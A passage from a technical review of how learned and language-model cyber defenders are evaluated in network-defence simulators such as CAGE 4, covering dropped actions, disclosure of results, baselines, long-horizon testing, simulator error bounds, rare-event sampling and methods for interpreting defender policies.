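| Defender | Score with check | Score without check | Points lost | Change in Restore charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 | 103.45 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 | 145.98 |

In each of the 100 episodes, H-MARL Expert carried out the same actions with and without its check. The network was equally well defended, but the loss doubled without the check. An agent that relies on the documented observation, which omits the busy flag, risks this penalty unless it tracks its own actions.

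The one-point penalty for each Restore affects the comparison even when every Restore runs. KEEP sends 77.46 Restores per episode, which account for 41.4% of its loss, while H-MARL Expert sends 37.20, which account for 27.3%. This difference accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two defenders. Reporting the number of Restores lets readers apply a different penalty. At ten points per Restore, which might be appropriate where outages are expensive, the same behaviour would score about −884 for KEEP and −471 for H-MARL Expert.

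Dropped actions also distort tests of human or automated supervision. Rice and colleagues wrote a rule that reads the simulator's true state and overrides KEEP whenever a host needs restoring. When the rule sent its orders immediately, about 74 of its 401.8 orders per episode ran, and the team scored −520.29. When it waited for each agent to be free, the team carried out the same actions and scored −192.84, which was not detectably different from KEEP alone. Someone who saw only the first score would conclude that supervision is very harmful.

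Measures reported alongside the return can be just as ambiguous. Recovery precision is the share of a defender's restorations that were correct. For KEEP, it is 45.6% if a restoration counts as correct only when the host was actually compromised, and 71.6% if an alert since the last clean-up is enough. A 2026 paper on a tree-search defender, ACDZero, reports 61% for KEEP and 71% for its own agent without defining a correct restoration, so readers can't tell which agent recovers better.

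The busy check's effect on training depends on when training stops. In all four training seeds, KEEP learned faster without the check and was ahead after 100 updates, but the version trained with the check was ahead from 200 updates until the comparison ended at 400. Stopping at 100 updates would therefore have reversed the ranking. This risk is common. The most frequent problem in the review by McFadden and colleagues is with policy convergence (whether training has settled), and it affects 71.2% of the papers at least in part.

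### What to disclose

Rice and colleagues also examined five published tables of CAGE 4 results, including the competition leaderboard. None gives enough detail to show that its numbers are comparable. One compares a team of seven defending agents with teams of five. The older CAGE 2 leaderboard did better, with a stated seed, 1,000 episodes per condition and 95% confidence intervals. The audit recommends five disclosures:

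1. Artifact: the exact trained weights and code version, and whether the weights are the released ones or a retraining.
2. Sampling and spread: how the policy selects actions, the environment and policy seeds, the number of episodes, and what the reported spread measures.
3. Criterion and scenario: what the score counts, by what rule and on which scenario. For a precision figure, this includes how the scorer decides that an action was correct.
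4. Adversary: which attacker the defender faced.
5. Counting: whether action counts refer to actions requested or actions carried out, with both numbers for Restore, and whether every agent's actions were subject to the charge.

The third item matters because "±" can mean different things in different papers. One paper uses it for variation among three runs of 500 episodes, and another for variation among single episodes, which can be more than ten times larger. The audit covers one simulator and two learned defenders, so its point values do not carry over to other benchmarks. The first four disclosures still apply there, and so does the fifth wherever actions take more than one step.

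### Baselines

A defender's score means little without alternatives to compare it with. The minimum comparison is with doing nothing, which is very easy to beat in CAGE 4. After only 100 updates, the retrained versions of KEEP averaged −2,210.5, about a third of the loss from doing nothing but still more than ten times the released policy's loss. Doing nothing is harder to beat in episodes without an attacker, where any unnecessary action lowers the defender's score.

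A baseline that acts at random shows whether activity alone earns a good score. A stricter baseline uses each type of action as often as the learned defender does but chooses the targets and times at random. If the learned defender barely beats the stricter baseline, it has learned how often to use each type of action but little about where or when.

A good hand-written rule is the most important baseline, because that is what an operator would otherwise install. Du and Kiekintveld use a fixed policy based on standard deception tactics and treat it as the minimum that a learned defender should exceed. The rule needs the same observations and actions as the learned defender and should get a similar amount of tuning time. A rule that reads the simulator's true state, like the one in the audit, is a useful reference point, but no operator could install it.

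Human analysts are the other realistic alternative, but there are few measured scores for them, and those come from cyber ranges. A claim that a learned defender can replace or outperform staff needs a test in which people get the same alerts, tools and time limits as the defender.

As of 2026, a comparison should also include a language-model agent, which reads a text description of the alerts and replies with an action. It needs no training on the network, so it is a direct alternative to a defender that takes millions of steps to train.

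### Learned defenders against language models

The language models did better in the most recent direct comparison, though the evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) splits the work between a planner, which picks a subnet to defend every five steps, and an executor, which decides at each step whether to place a decoy, isolate a host or do nothing. The experiments used Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. The learned defender used PPO for both roles and was retrained for each network size, while the language models received no extra training. The table shows the percentage of steps in which the attacker disrupted a service.

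| Planner and executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO for both | 1.22 | 5.10 | 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B planner, PPO executor | 16.45 | 3.20 | 9.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B for both | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B for both | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Trendyol-70B (security model) for both | 0.05 | 2.80 | 11.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B for both | 4.45 | 5.75 | 14.10 |

The gap on the largest network is too wide to be explained by ordinary noise between episodes. The benefit comes mainly from the executor, since replacing only the planner helped much less and made performance far worse on the smallest network. The results for Trendyol-70B show that size and security training do not guarantee success.

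But the comparison uses only one random seed and 20 episodes of 100 steps, and it includes neither a hand-written rule nor a defender that does nothing. The PPO results also do not fit this protocol. Twenty episodes contain 2,000 steps, so every percentage should be a multiple of 0.05, but the reported 1.22% would be 24.4 steps. The PPO figures apparently come from a different number of steps.

For critical infrastructure, the biggest omission is a measure of how much the defence itself disrupts the network. Doppalapudi and colleagues penalise needless isolation in the reward, but they report neither the returns nor the number of hosts isolated, so a defender that cut off much of the network could do well on the measures they publish. It is also unknown whether Cyberwheel drops actions in the way CAGE 4 does.

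Tholl, Rivest and colleagues found a smaller advantage in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (July 2026). In a modified version of CAGE 2, they tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained on security text. With a carefully written prompt, the model averaged a reward of about 70, roughly 35% more than with an earlier prompt. Rewards in this version can be positive, so they are not comparable with ordinary CAGE 2 scores. The researchers then trained a network of 64,910 parameters to copy the model's choices, which took 240 episodes.

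The copy beat a standard PPO agent, even when PPO trained for 50,000 episodes. Some of the ten PPO runs surpassed it, and after about 23,000 episodes their average sometimes did too, but only briefly. The result was less clear on nine other networks of 4 to 12 hosts. PPO overtook the copy on the seven-host network and roughly caught up on four others. Tholl and colleagues also revised the prompt repeatedly while watching its score in the simulator, which gave the language model some of the benefit of training on the test. Their method still looks promising for plants, because the copy needs far less computing power than the language model.

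*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in an earlier comparison, where a retrained KEEP team outscored a team run by GPT-4o-mini in CAGE 4. The comparison used only two episodes per condition, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then. Dropped actions may also have lowered its score. Rice and colleagues point out that the prompt offered no option to wait. In about a fifth of the decisions analysed from one episode, an agent ordered a new analysis while its previous action was still in progress.

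These studies may be so small because language-model agents are slow to run. Castro and colleagues report that a run took 45.2 seconds with KEEP and 4,704.6 seconds with GPT-4o-mini. Each run had two episodes of 500 steps, so the language-model team took nearly five seconds per step. That would be fast enough for a plant where a step lasts 30 seconds, but it is a serious obstacle to testing. At that speed, the 2,900 episodes in the sample-size example would take 79 days if run one after another, compared with about 18 hours for KEEP. Running episodes in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the cost of using the model.

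There is even less evidence on price. Doppalapudi and colleagues report using a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor but give no price or time per decision. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) is a better example of how to report cost, although it tests security investigations and includes no learned defender. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points at $2.98 per 1,000 points, or about $29 in total, including paid search tools. For DeepSeek v4 Flash, doubling the spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised the score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Evaluations of a defender that runs all day need the same kind of figures per day of operation, plus the cost of training and retraining if the defender is learned.

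## Testing over long periods

The benchmark scores above come from short runs of 100 steps in CAGE 2 and 500 in CAGE 4. Hicks and colleagues point out that some attackers gain access months or years before they strike, and that real networks, unlike simulated ones, rarely return to a clean starting state. A defender in a power company would also have to keep working through years of software updates and machine replacements.

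### Steps, horizons and hours

Papers do not always distinguish between three lengths of time. The training horizon is how far ahead the agent learned to consider consequences, which depends on the episode length and the discount factor. The test horizon is how long the scored run lasts. The third is the real time that one step represents. A CAGE 4 episode would cover about four hours at 30 seconds per step and about three weeks at one hour per step.

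*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested defenders for two hours at a time. *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (Mern, Hatch and colleagues, 2021) simulated an industrial network for months. The table lists these alongside two shorter tests.

| Test | Steps per episode | Real time per step | Time covered |
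|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Kiekintveld, live testbed | 100 | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Le and Stadler, tank plant | 100 | 30 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Nyberg and colleagues, cyber range | 240 | 30 seconds | 2 hours |
| Mern and colleagues, simulator | Up to 5,000 | 1 hour | 208 days |

### Discounting and the effective horizon

A cost that lies t steps ahead enters the agent's calculation with weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a cost 500 steps away has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7% of its value. The weights of all future steps add up to

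1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

which is 100 when γ is 0.99. This sum is the effective horizon. The agent behaves roughly as if it counted the next 100 steps in full and ignored everything after them. If a step lasts 30 seconds, 100 steps are 50 minutes.

A discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, which is about four days if each step lasts an hour. A paper therefore needs to report the step length as well as γ for readers to work out the horizon in hours or days. Mern and colleagues used hourly steps and γ = 0.9995, for an effective horizon of 2,000 hours, or 83 days. An agent with 30-second steps would need γ ≈ 0.99999 for an effective horizon of a month.

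Discounting matters most when an attacker goes quiet. In the simulator of Mern and colleagues, the intruder must study records of the industrial process before striking, which takes about 540 hours and raises no alerts. With their settings, damage at the end of that wait keeps 76% of its weight when the agent makes decisions at the start. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and 30-second steps, the wait lasts 64,800 steps and the weight falls to about 10⁻²⁸³, so the agent would have no reason to evict the intruder at the start. Longer training episodes would not help unless γ was also raised.

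Raising the discount factor, γ, makes learning harder. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested several standard algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games that run without a time limit, and all of them did badly when γ was large. Short episodes can hide this problem. Reward centring partly remedies it by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward, so that the agent learns from differences instead of a large constant total. This helped across the algorithms, but long-run performance still fell as γ approached 1. Network defence probably poses the same difficulty, though the same numbers may not hold.

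### False alarms over days and months

False alerts that look harmless in a short test add up over long use. Nyberg and colleagues ran their cyber range with simulated staff and no attacker, and measured an average 3.3% chance of a false alert per 30-second step for each type of attack activity they monitored. A day has 2,880 steps, so a type with this average rate produces 2,880 × 0.033 ≈ 95 false alerts a day. If all 11 monitored types have this rate, the defender faces about 1,045 false alerts a day. If the types are also independent, 31% of steps contain at least one.

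Suppose a defender receives about 1,000 false alerts a day and responds to 1% of them. It would make about ten needless responses a day, which few plants would tolerate if the response were a restart. But a 50-minute episode contains only about 36 false alerts, so roughly 70% of such episodes would show no needless response.

A thousand 50-minute episodes cover about 35 days of operation, enough to measure the false alarm rate well if each error is independent of what came before. Short episodes cannot reveal problems that build up, such as a backlog of machines awaiting repair or an intruder who returns while half the servers are down. They also cannot show how operators react over time. Operators who see ten false responses a day may switch the agent off by the second week.

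Converting action rates into daily counts makes results easier to judge. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes CAGE 4 defenders that act in 6% to 7% of steps, while ordinary PPO agents act in about a third. At 30 seconds per step, the defenders take roughly 190 actions a day and the ordinary PPO agents take 960. Some of those actions only inspect a machine, so they should be counted separately from restarts and blocked connections.

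### How simulator error accumulates

In long simulated runs, small errors at each step can add up to a large difference between the simulator and the real system. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between their next-state probabilities. Suppose both start in the same state, follow the same policy, and are matched as closely as their probabilities allow. At each step they diverge with probability at most δ, so the probability that they have diverged after t steps is at most min(1, tδ).

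If every reward lies between 0 and 1, two systems that have parted can differ by at most 1 per step. Over H steps, the gap in total reward is therefore at most

Σ min(1, tδ), for t = 0 to H − 1

With δ = 0.001 and 500 steps, the sum is 0.001 × (0 + 1 + … + 499), or about 125 out of a possible 500. Over 5,000 steps, the first 1,000 contribute about 500. By then the bound on the chance of divergence has reached 1, so each of the remaining 4,000 steps adds 1. The total is about 4,500 out of a possible 5,000, so the simulated score guarantees almost nothing.

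This simple sum overstates the worst case, because systems that have already parted cannot part for the first time again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the probability that the two systems are still together, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. When the two systems share the same rewards, their bound is

H − (1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ) / δ

| Steps | Simple bound | Bound of Lobel and Parr | Gap if the systems can rejoin |
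|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 125 | 106 | 22 |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,007 | 236 |

No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions, as a simple example proves. In one system, a machine receives a reward of 1 per step forever. In the other, it has a 0.1% chance per step of entering a state with no reward, from which it never recovers. Real plants do recover, and the defender's job is to make them recover. If systems that have diverged have a 2% chance per step of returning to the same state, the gap in total reward over 5,000 steps is only 236, as the last column of the table shows. Real errors may also partly cancel, or occur mainly in states that the policy seldom visits.

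The gaps can also be larger than in the example, because 0.001 is an assumed value and δ has to cover the worst state. A simulator that lacks an attack technique is wrong by far more than 0.1% wherever a real attacker would use it. Training in the simulator adds to the risk because, as Lobel and Parr show, the best policy for the simulator can fall short of the best policy for the real system by up to twice the bound on the gap.

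Errors can still accumulate when a simulator uses longer steps. If a 30-second step has an error of 0.001, the error can reach about 11% over an hour, so anyone building an hourly simulator has to check its hourly probabilities against data. Researchers who train agents inside learned models often keep simulated runs short for this reason. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) links the use of fewer than ten steps to an error bound that grows with the square of the effective horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds that better mathematical analysis will not shrink the bound much further, and that progress has to come from better ways of training the simulator.

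### The longest published runs

The longest published test of a learned defender appears to be the 2021 simulation by Mern and colleagues. The simulated network has 25 workstations and three servers on its upper level, with five operator stations and 50 PLCs below. The attacker starts on one upper-level machine and can work as many hours as two full-time people. It takes over more machines, finds the PLCs, and then disrupts them or destroys the equipment. If the defender undoes some of this progress, the attacker returns to an earlier stage.

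The defender learned with a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Because alerts are sparse, a separate filter keeps a running estimate of each machine's condition and passes it to the network. Each defender in the table faced 100 attacks of up to 5,000 hourly steps each.

| Defender | PLCs offline at the end | Cost of its actions per hour | Machines compromised, on average |
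|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Playbook with fixed responses to alerts | 0.0 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Expert rules using the filter | 5.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Random choice of actions and machines | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The learned defender disrupted the network almost 30% less than the playbook but protected the PLCs no better, since even the random defender kept all of them running for the full period. The test is therefore more informative about disruption than about protection. Even the disruption result is hard to interpret, because under the study's scoring a score of 0.15 could come from 15 workstation reboots or 15 simple malware scans every hour, and an average doesn't show which the agent chose.

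The playbook did worse against a faster, less cautious attacker, losing 0.45 PLCs on average while the learned defender still lost none. Both eventually failed as the attacker got better at hiding its traces, but the playbook failed sooner.

Seven simulated months were also quieter than seven real months would be. The simulator produced about 1.4 false alerts a day, compared with about a thousand implied by the cyber-range measurement. The two systems count alerts differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The filter had learned its probabilities from 1,000 runs of the same simulator. The simulated network also received no software updates, and staff never replaced their machines.

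Newer work on long-range planning does not fill this gap. In *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning*, Huff, Dale and colleagues (2026) train an agent to choose security improvements, such as network segmentation or user training, for a planning period like a monthly sprint. The agent picks one set of improvements within its budget at the start, and ten simulated adversaries then attack until one causes damage or all run out of resources. The agent won 37.5% of 1,000 episodes, and a conventional optimiser won 33.9% of the same episodes. On a different set of episodes, they won 2.6% and 1.8%, so the choice of episodes affected the win rate far more than the choice of planner.

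Each of these episodes covers a single period with a fixed set of measures, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of the previous month's decisions or revise them. Huff and colleagues leave changing the measures over time to future work. There is thus little evidence about how learned defenders perform over months, and apparently none from a run that combines a slow attacker, realistic false alarms and a changing network.

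### Runs without resets

The easiest long test is to run a trained policy well past the length of its training episodes. If a defender trained on 100-step episodes loses two points per 100 steps at the start of a 10,000-step run and six at the end, some problem is building up. The tester should plot the loss over time, because a single average would hide the trend. Removing any reward for merely reaching the end also helps. Mern and colleagues give a single reward at the time limit regardless of the network's condition, so an intruder still present at hour 5,000 has no further effect on the score.

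Training without resets is harder. Wan and colleagues compared robot tasks that never reset with versions that reset at random, at most once per 100 steps on average. Resets improved PPO's final reward rate by between 0.4% and 34%, depending on the task, and that of another common algorithm by more than 1,300% in one task. They helped partly because agents without resets got stuck in poor situations and did not explore their way out, and partly because some inputs drifted. A swimming robot's angle kept growing beyond any value it had seen before, and three of the four algorithms did far better once the researchers limited the angle to a single turn. A network defender could have the same trouble with an input such as the total number of alerts since installation.

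A continuing run of 10,000 steps also gives fewer independent samples than 100 episodes of 100 steps, because a bad event early on can affect everything after it. Confidence intervals should come from several separate runs, or from blocks of a single run that are long enough for such effects to fade.

The time until the first disruption is a useful measure for these runs. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* reports that, against an ordinary attacker, the baseline defender held out for at least 15 steps in 95% of episodes, and two alternatives held out for at least 11. Each figure depends on the two or three fastest attacks, because there were only 50 episodes. Runs that end without a disruption belong in the analysis as "longer than the test", since dropping them would make the defender look worse than it is.

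### Scheduled changes

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes fixed rules for how a system responds. McFadden and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in security because systems evolve and attackers adapt. This gradual change is called drift, and even routine maintenance can cause it. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested attack agents trained on five versions of a network that differed only in their addresses. On a sixth version with new addresses, agents that relied on specific addresses failed badly, although nothing else had changed. A defender that recognises machines by address could fail in the same way.

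A drift test needs a schedule of changes to the simulated plant, such as monthly software patches, a new workstation in week 6, new addresses in week 10 and, from week 14, a nightly backup that doubles traffic. For comparison, the tester runs the same policy with the same seeds on an unchanged network. The two runs will also diverge for random reasons, so the tester needs many pairs. If the operator plans to retrain the agent every quarter, the test should include the retraining and any failures it introduces.

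Testing over long periods mainly takes engineering time, because someone has to model each change and check that the simulator handles it correctly. There are too many possible schedules of changes to test them all. Maintenance records from a real plant are the best guide to which changes to include.

### Slow attackers and bursts of attacks

Even the slow attackers in benchmarks act within short episodes. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) describes the "stealthy" scan in CAGE 4, which takes three steps instead of one and raises an alert 25% of the time instead of 75%. A tester can go further by making the attacker wait for a random period, from hours to months, after each stage. False alarms must continue during the wait, or remembering the earlier alerts will be unrealistically easy for the defender. A policy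 that sees only its last ten observations, at 30 seconds each, can no longer see the first alert after five minutes.

Attacks may also come in bursts. *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Hawkes Jump-Diffusions* (2026) uses a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident temporarily raises the chance of more. If one incident per month arises on its own and each incident directly triggers 0.5 more on average, the long-run rate is 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 per month, with many of them close together. A defender that has only faced one attack per episode, starting from a clean network, has not had to respond to a second attack while repairing the damage from the first.

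Most steps in long runs are uneventful, so these runs use a lot of computing time for each useful decision. An event-driven simulator saves some of that time by jumping from one event to the next. Hicks and colleagues cite R3ACE as an example, but note that its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem. Hicks and colleagues also suggest simplifying the decision by treating it as an optimal stopping problem, in which the defender chooses at each moment only whether to intervene or continue. This suits open-ended tasks but leaves out the choice among many responses.

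### Faster simulators

Mern and colleagues needed about 100 hours to train for 1.25 million steps, which equal 143 years of simulated time but only 250 full-length episodes. Newer simulators are much faster. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) reports 250,000 steps per second from a simplified version of a simulator for office and OT networks.

That speed comes from running 4,096 copies at once, so each copy advances by only about 61 steps per second. Simulating a year in 30-second steps would take about 1.05 million steps per copy, or nearly five hours, and would produce 4,096 simulated years in total. This estimate excludes the time the policy needs to choose its actions.

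A reduced simulator runs faster because it leaves out detail, so it is likely to have a larger error per step, and that error matters most in long runs. It makes sense to search for failures with the fast simulator and then replay the worst cases in a more detailed one.

### Rare-event sampling

Some failures are too rare to find by running more episodes. Suppose a defender lets an attacker shut down the plant in one episode out of 10,000. A tester who runs 4,000 ordinary episodes has a 67% chance of seeing no shutdown.

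Splitting divides the path to failure into stages. In this example, the attacker might take over a workstation, reach the control network, learn how the process works and finally shut it down. The tester saves the simulator's state whenever a run reaches a new stage, then starts many new runs from the saved states. If the chance of passing each stage is one in ten, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, the standard error is about 19% of the estimate in the ideal case. Ordinary simulation would need nearly 280,000 runs to reach the same standard error. The method requires a simulator that can save and restore its complete state, and enough different saved states at each stage to be representative.

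Importance sampling makes rare events more common in testing, then weights the results to correct for the change. In MiniCAGE, each exploit has a 5% chance of being hidden from the defender, so three in a row are hidden once in 8,000 attempts. If the tester raises the chance to 50%, this happens once in eight attempts, and each case is weighted by (0.05 / 0.5)³, or one thousandth. Testers should change the odds of only a few important events, because the corrections multiply, and changing the odds at every step of a long run would give a few runs nearly all the weight.

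Both methods estimate how often the defender fails in the simulator, and small modelling errors strongly affect estimates of rare failures. If the true chance of passing each of the four stages were 20% instead of 10%, the plant would shut down 16 times as often as estimated.

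## Finding out what a policy responds to

A search for rare failures might find an episode in which the defender reset a tank process that was running normally. The return reflects the effect of this mistake but doesn't explain why the defender made it. Nyberg and colleagues could analyse the actions of their cyber-range defenders but write that they could not directly interpret what the policies had encoded. Inspecting such a policy involves three questions, each of which needs its own method.

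| Question | Method | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent usually do? | Behaviour record | Logs of many episodes |
| Why did it choose this action now? | Feature removal or Shapley values | The trained policy, and a way to query it |
| What would it do if one thing were different? | Counterfactual test | The policy and a simulator that can restore a saved state |

### Behaviour records

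A behaviour record lists the defender's and attacker's actions, the defender's observation and the true state of each host at every step. *CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a tool that stores this information for CybORG and draws the agent's view of the network next to the true one. Comparing the two views helps to locate a fault, which lies in the policy if the defender ignored an intruder that its observation showed, or in the sensors if the observation showed nothing. The record should list the actions that the simulator carried out, because CAGE 4 drops some requested actions.

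Two agents with similar returns can behave very differently. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) examined the agents that came first and third in CAGE 2, from the teams Cardiffuni and Mindrake respectively. They ran each agent for 9,000 episodes and logged the state of every host before each move. Cardiffuni's agent scored slightly better against both active attackers at every episode length. Mindrake's agent mostly planted decoys, while Cardiffuni's mostly analysed hosts and tried to remove intruders.

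In every 1,000 actions, Cardiffuni's agent chose Remove about 560 times. Nearly all of these removals did nothing, because fewer than three targeted a host where the attacker had the limited access that Remove can clear. CAGE 2 does not penalize Remove, so the agent's return does not reflect these wasted actions. A penalty of only 0.1 per removal would lower the return by another 5.6 points per 100 steps. On a real machine, a needless removal could also stop a legitimate program.

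Both agents also seemed to overuse Restore. About 65% to 70% of their restorations were on hosts where the attacker had only limited access, and Claypoole and colleagues conclude that Remove would have worked equally well without the penalty. That conclusion depends on the defender moving first, as they describe it. If the attacker moves first, Remove may come too late, and Restore would be the sensible choice.

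Records of the attackers' progress show how much of a defender's success comes from a weak opponent. Between 40% and 45% of the attackers' attempts to gain full control targeted hosts they already fully controlled. After an exploit failed, they tended to try the same one again. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given full control immediately, but an attacker that learned from its failures would probably waste less time on decoys.

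Policies with the same action counts can still differ in timing. Suppose two defenders each restore a host in 10 steps out of 100, one only after an alert and the other every tenth step, whatever is happening. A transition table, which counts how often each action follows each alert or earlier action, would show the difference. In the CAGE 2 episodes that Claypoole and colleagues plotted, both agents responded to a break-in on the enterprise subnet with an immediate Restore, then each went back to the action it used most.

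### Removing features

Feature removal, or ablation, hides part of the observation and measures how much worse the agent performs. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) provide an early example for network defence in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three specialist defenders for CAGE 2, all with PPO. One, which they call PPO, faced the Meander attacker, and the other two faced B-line. Of these two, the action-knowledge agent (AK) received the usual 52 bits, four per host, plus one bit for whether its last action had succeeded. The state-representation agent (SR) received similar information as 27 numbers.

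The researchers removed three kinds of information one at a time: the attacker's access to each host, whether the attacker had scanned it, and whether the previous action had succeeded. With all three, the PPO agent lost 17.7 points per 100-step episode. It lost 44.7 without the scan information and 781 without the access information, about as much as 78 disruptions of the critical server. Removing the information about the previous action roughly doubled AK's loss, to 30.4, and tripled SR's, to 40.6.

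Foley and colleagues take the importance of the access information as a sign that the agents are aware that they need to remove attackers. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the policies choose much worse actions without it. Even the size of the effect is hard to interpret, because the paper does not specify what replaced the missing values. If they were replaced with zero, and zero means "no access", the agent received a false report that the network was clean, and doing nothing would have been a reasonable response.

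The paper also does not say whether the agents were retrained. Removing a feature from a trained policy tests whether that policy uses it, while retraining without the feature tests whether the task requires it, since a new policy might learn to do the task with the remaining inputs. Removing a feature from a trained policy also shows how the agent would respond to a failed sensor in a plant, provided the feature is replaced with the value the agent would receive during that failure.

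### Shapley values

Removing one feature at a time can give misleading results when features work together. Suppose the tank defender resets the workstation with probability 0.90 when it sees both a jump in traffic and a series of failed logins. With only the traffic jump, the probability is 0.30, with only the failed logins it is 0.20, and with neither it is 0.10. When both are present, hiding the traffic jump lowers the probability by 0.70 and hiding the failed logins lowers it by 0.60. These drops add up to 1.30, although the two features together raise the probability by only 0.80.

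Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the 0.80 between the features. The value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where n is the number of features, the sum covers every set C of features that leaves out i, and v(C) is the probability of the action when the policy knows only the features in C. This is the average effect of revealing feature i, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. In the example:

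- Traffic: ½ (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.45
- Logins: ½ (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.35

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) lists four properties that only Shapley values satisfy together. The shares add up to the total effect, features with identical effects get equal shares, a feature with no effect gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two functions are the sums of the separate shares. The paper also proves that a feature's signed contributions to an action's probability average to zero over the states the policy visits in the long run. A summary across many steps should therefore use absolute values or show the whole distribution.

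The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so 52 separate bits would produce about 4.5 quadrillion sets. Testers therefore have to sample the sets or treat related inputs as one feature. Foley and colleagues applied SHAP, a widely used software framework for this, and found the same ranking for all three agents, with access first and scans second.

Correlated features cause a deeper problem, because v(C) requires some assumption about the missing values. Suppose the defender's policy uses only traffic, resetting with probability 0.90 after a jump and 0.10 on average, and that traffic jumps and failed logins always occur together. One method fills in the missing feature independently of the known one. It correctly gives traffic 0.80 and logins 0, but it queries the policy about a traffic jump without failed logins, which never occurs. The network was not trained on such inputs, so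 its outputs for them may be arbitrary. The other method, called on-manifold, fills in only values that fit the known ones. Because either feature then implies the other, each gets 0.40, even though the policy never uses the logins. Treating the two as a single feature avoids both problems but doesn't show which one matters.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that Shapley values calculated for a policy's output explain its decisions but not its performance, because a feature can change many actions without affecting the return. Shapley values calculated for the output of the critic, the network that estimates future return, explain neither the policy's decisions nor its performance.

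### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can use attribution scores to form a hypothesis about what a policy responds to, then test it with an intervention. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps, which shade the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 papers on game-playing agents. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

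Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by altering the game. In the maze game Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. When the researchers altered the score in four ways, the agent's performance fell by very different amounts, but the maps barely changed. The maps also suggested that the agent watched for nearby enemies, but moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the shading. The researchers recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses that are precise enough for an experiment to disprove.

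The same approach works for a network defender. The tester saves the simulator just before an unexplained reset, makes a copy and changes one fact in it. The simulator, not the tester, should produce the new observation, since editing the observation directly can create combinations that no monitoring system would report. The tester then compares the probabilities of each action and runs both versions forward many times to see whether the outcome changes. These are some useful changes:

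| Change | What a sound policy should do |
|---|---|
| Swap two identical workstations | Switch its response to the other workstation |
| Give every machine a new address | Act as before |
| Replace the intruder with an engineer moving files | Reset less often |
| Move the intrusion from an office PC to the engineering workstation | Respond sooner or more strongly |

If the third change leaves the observation identical, the policy cannot tell the cases apart and needs a better sensor. Atrey and colleagues caution that repeated interventions suit recurrent networks poorly, because these networks can remember earlier inputs. For a policy with memory, the tester should replay the whole history with the change in place from the start.

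A counterfactual test could uncover a weakness in Foley and colleagues' full defence. One of their controllers chooses a specialist at step four and keeps it for the rest of the episode. It picks the Meander specialist if the attacker has scanned two different hosts by then, and the B-line specialist otherwise. It identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes. But a Meander attacker that delayed its second scan until step five would probably face the wrong specialist, and the SR agent loses about 270 points against Meander, compared with 13 against B-line.

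A long episode contains too many steps to test by hand. *StateMask* narrows the search by training a second network that makes the agent act at random at some steps without harming its final result. The steps where random actions would harm that result are the critical ones, so counterfactual tests can start there.

### Explanations during training

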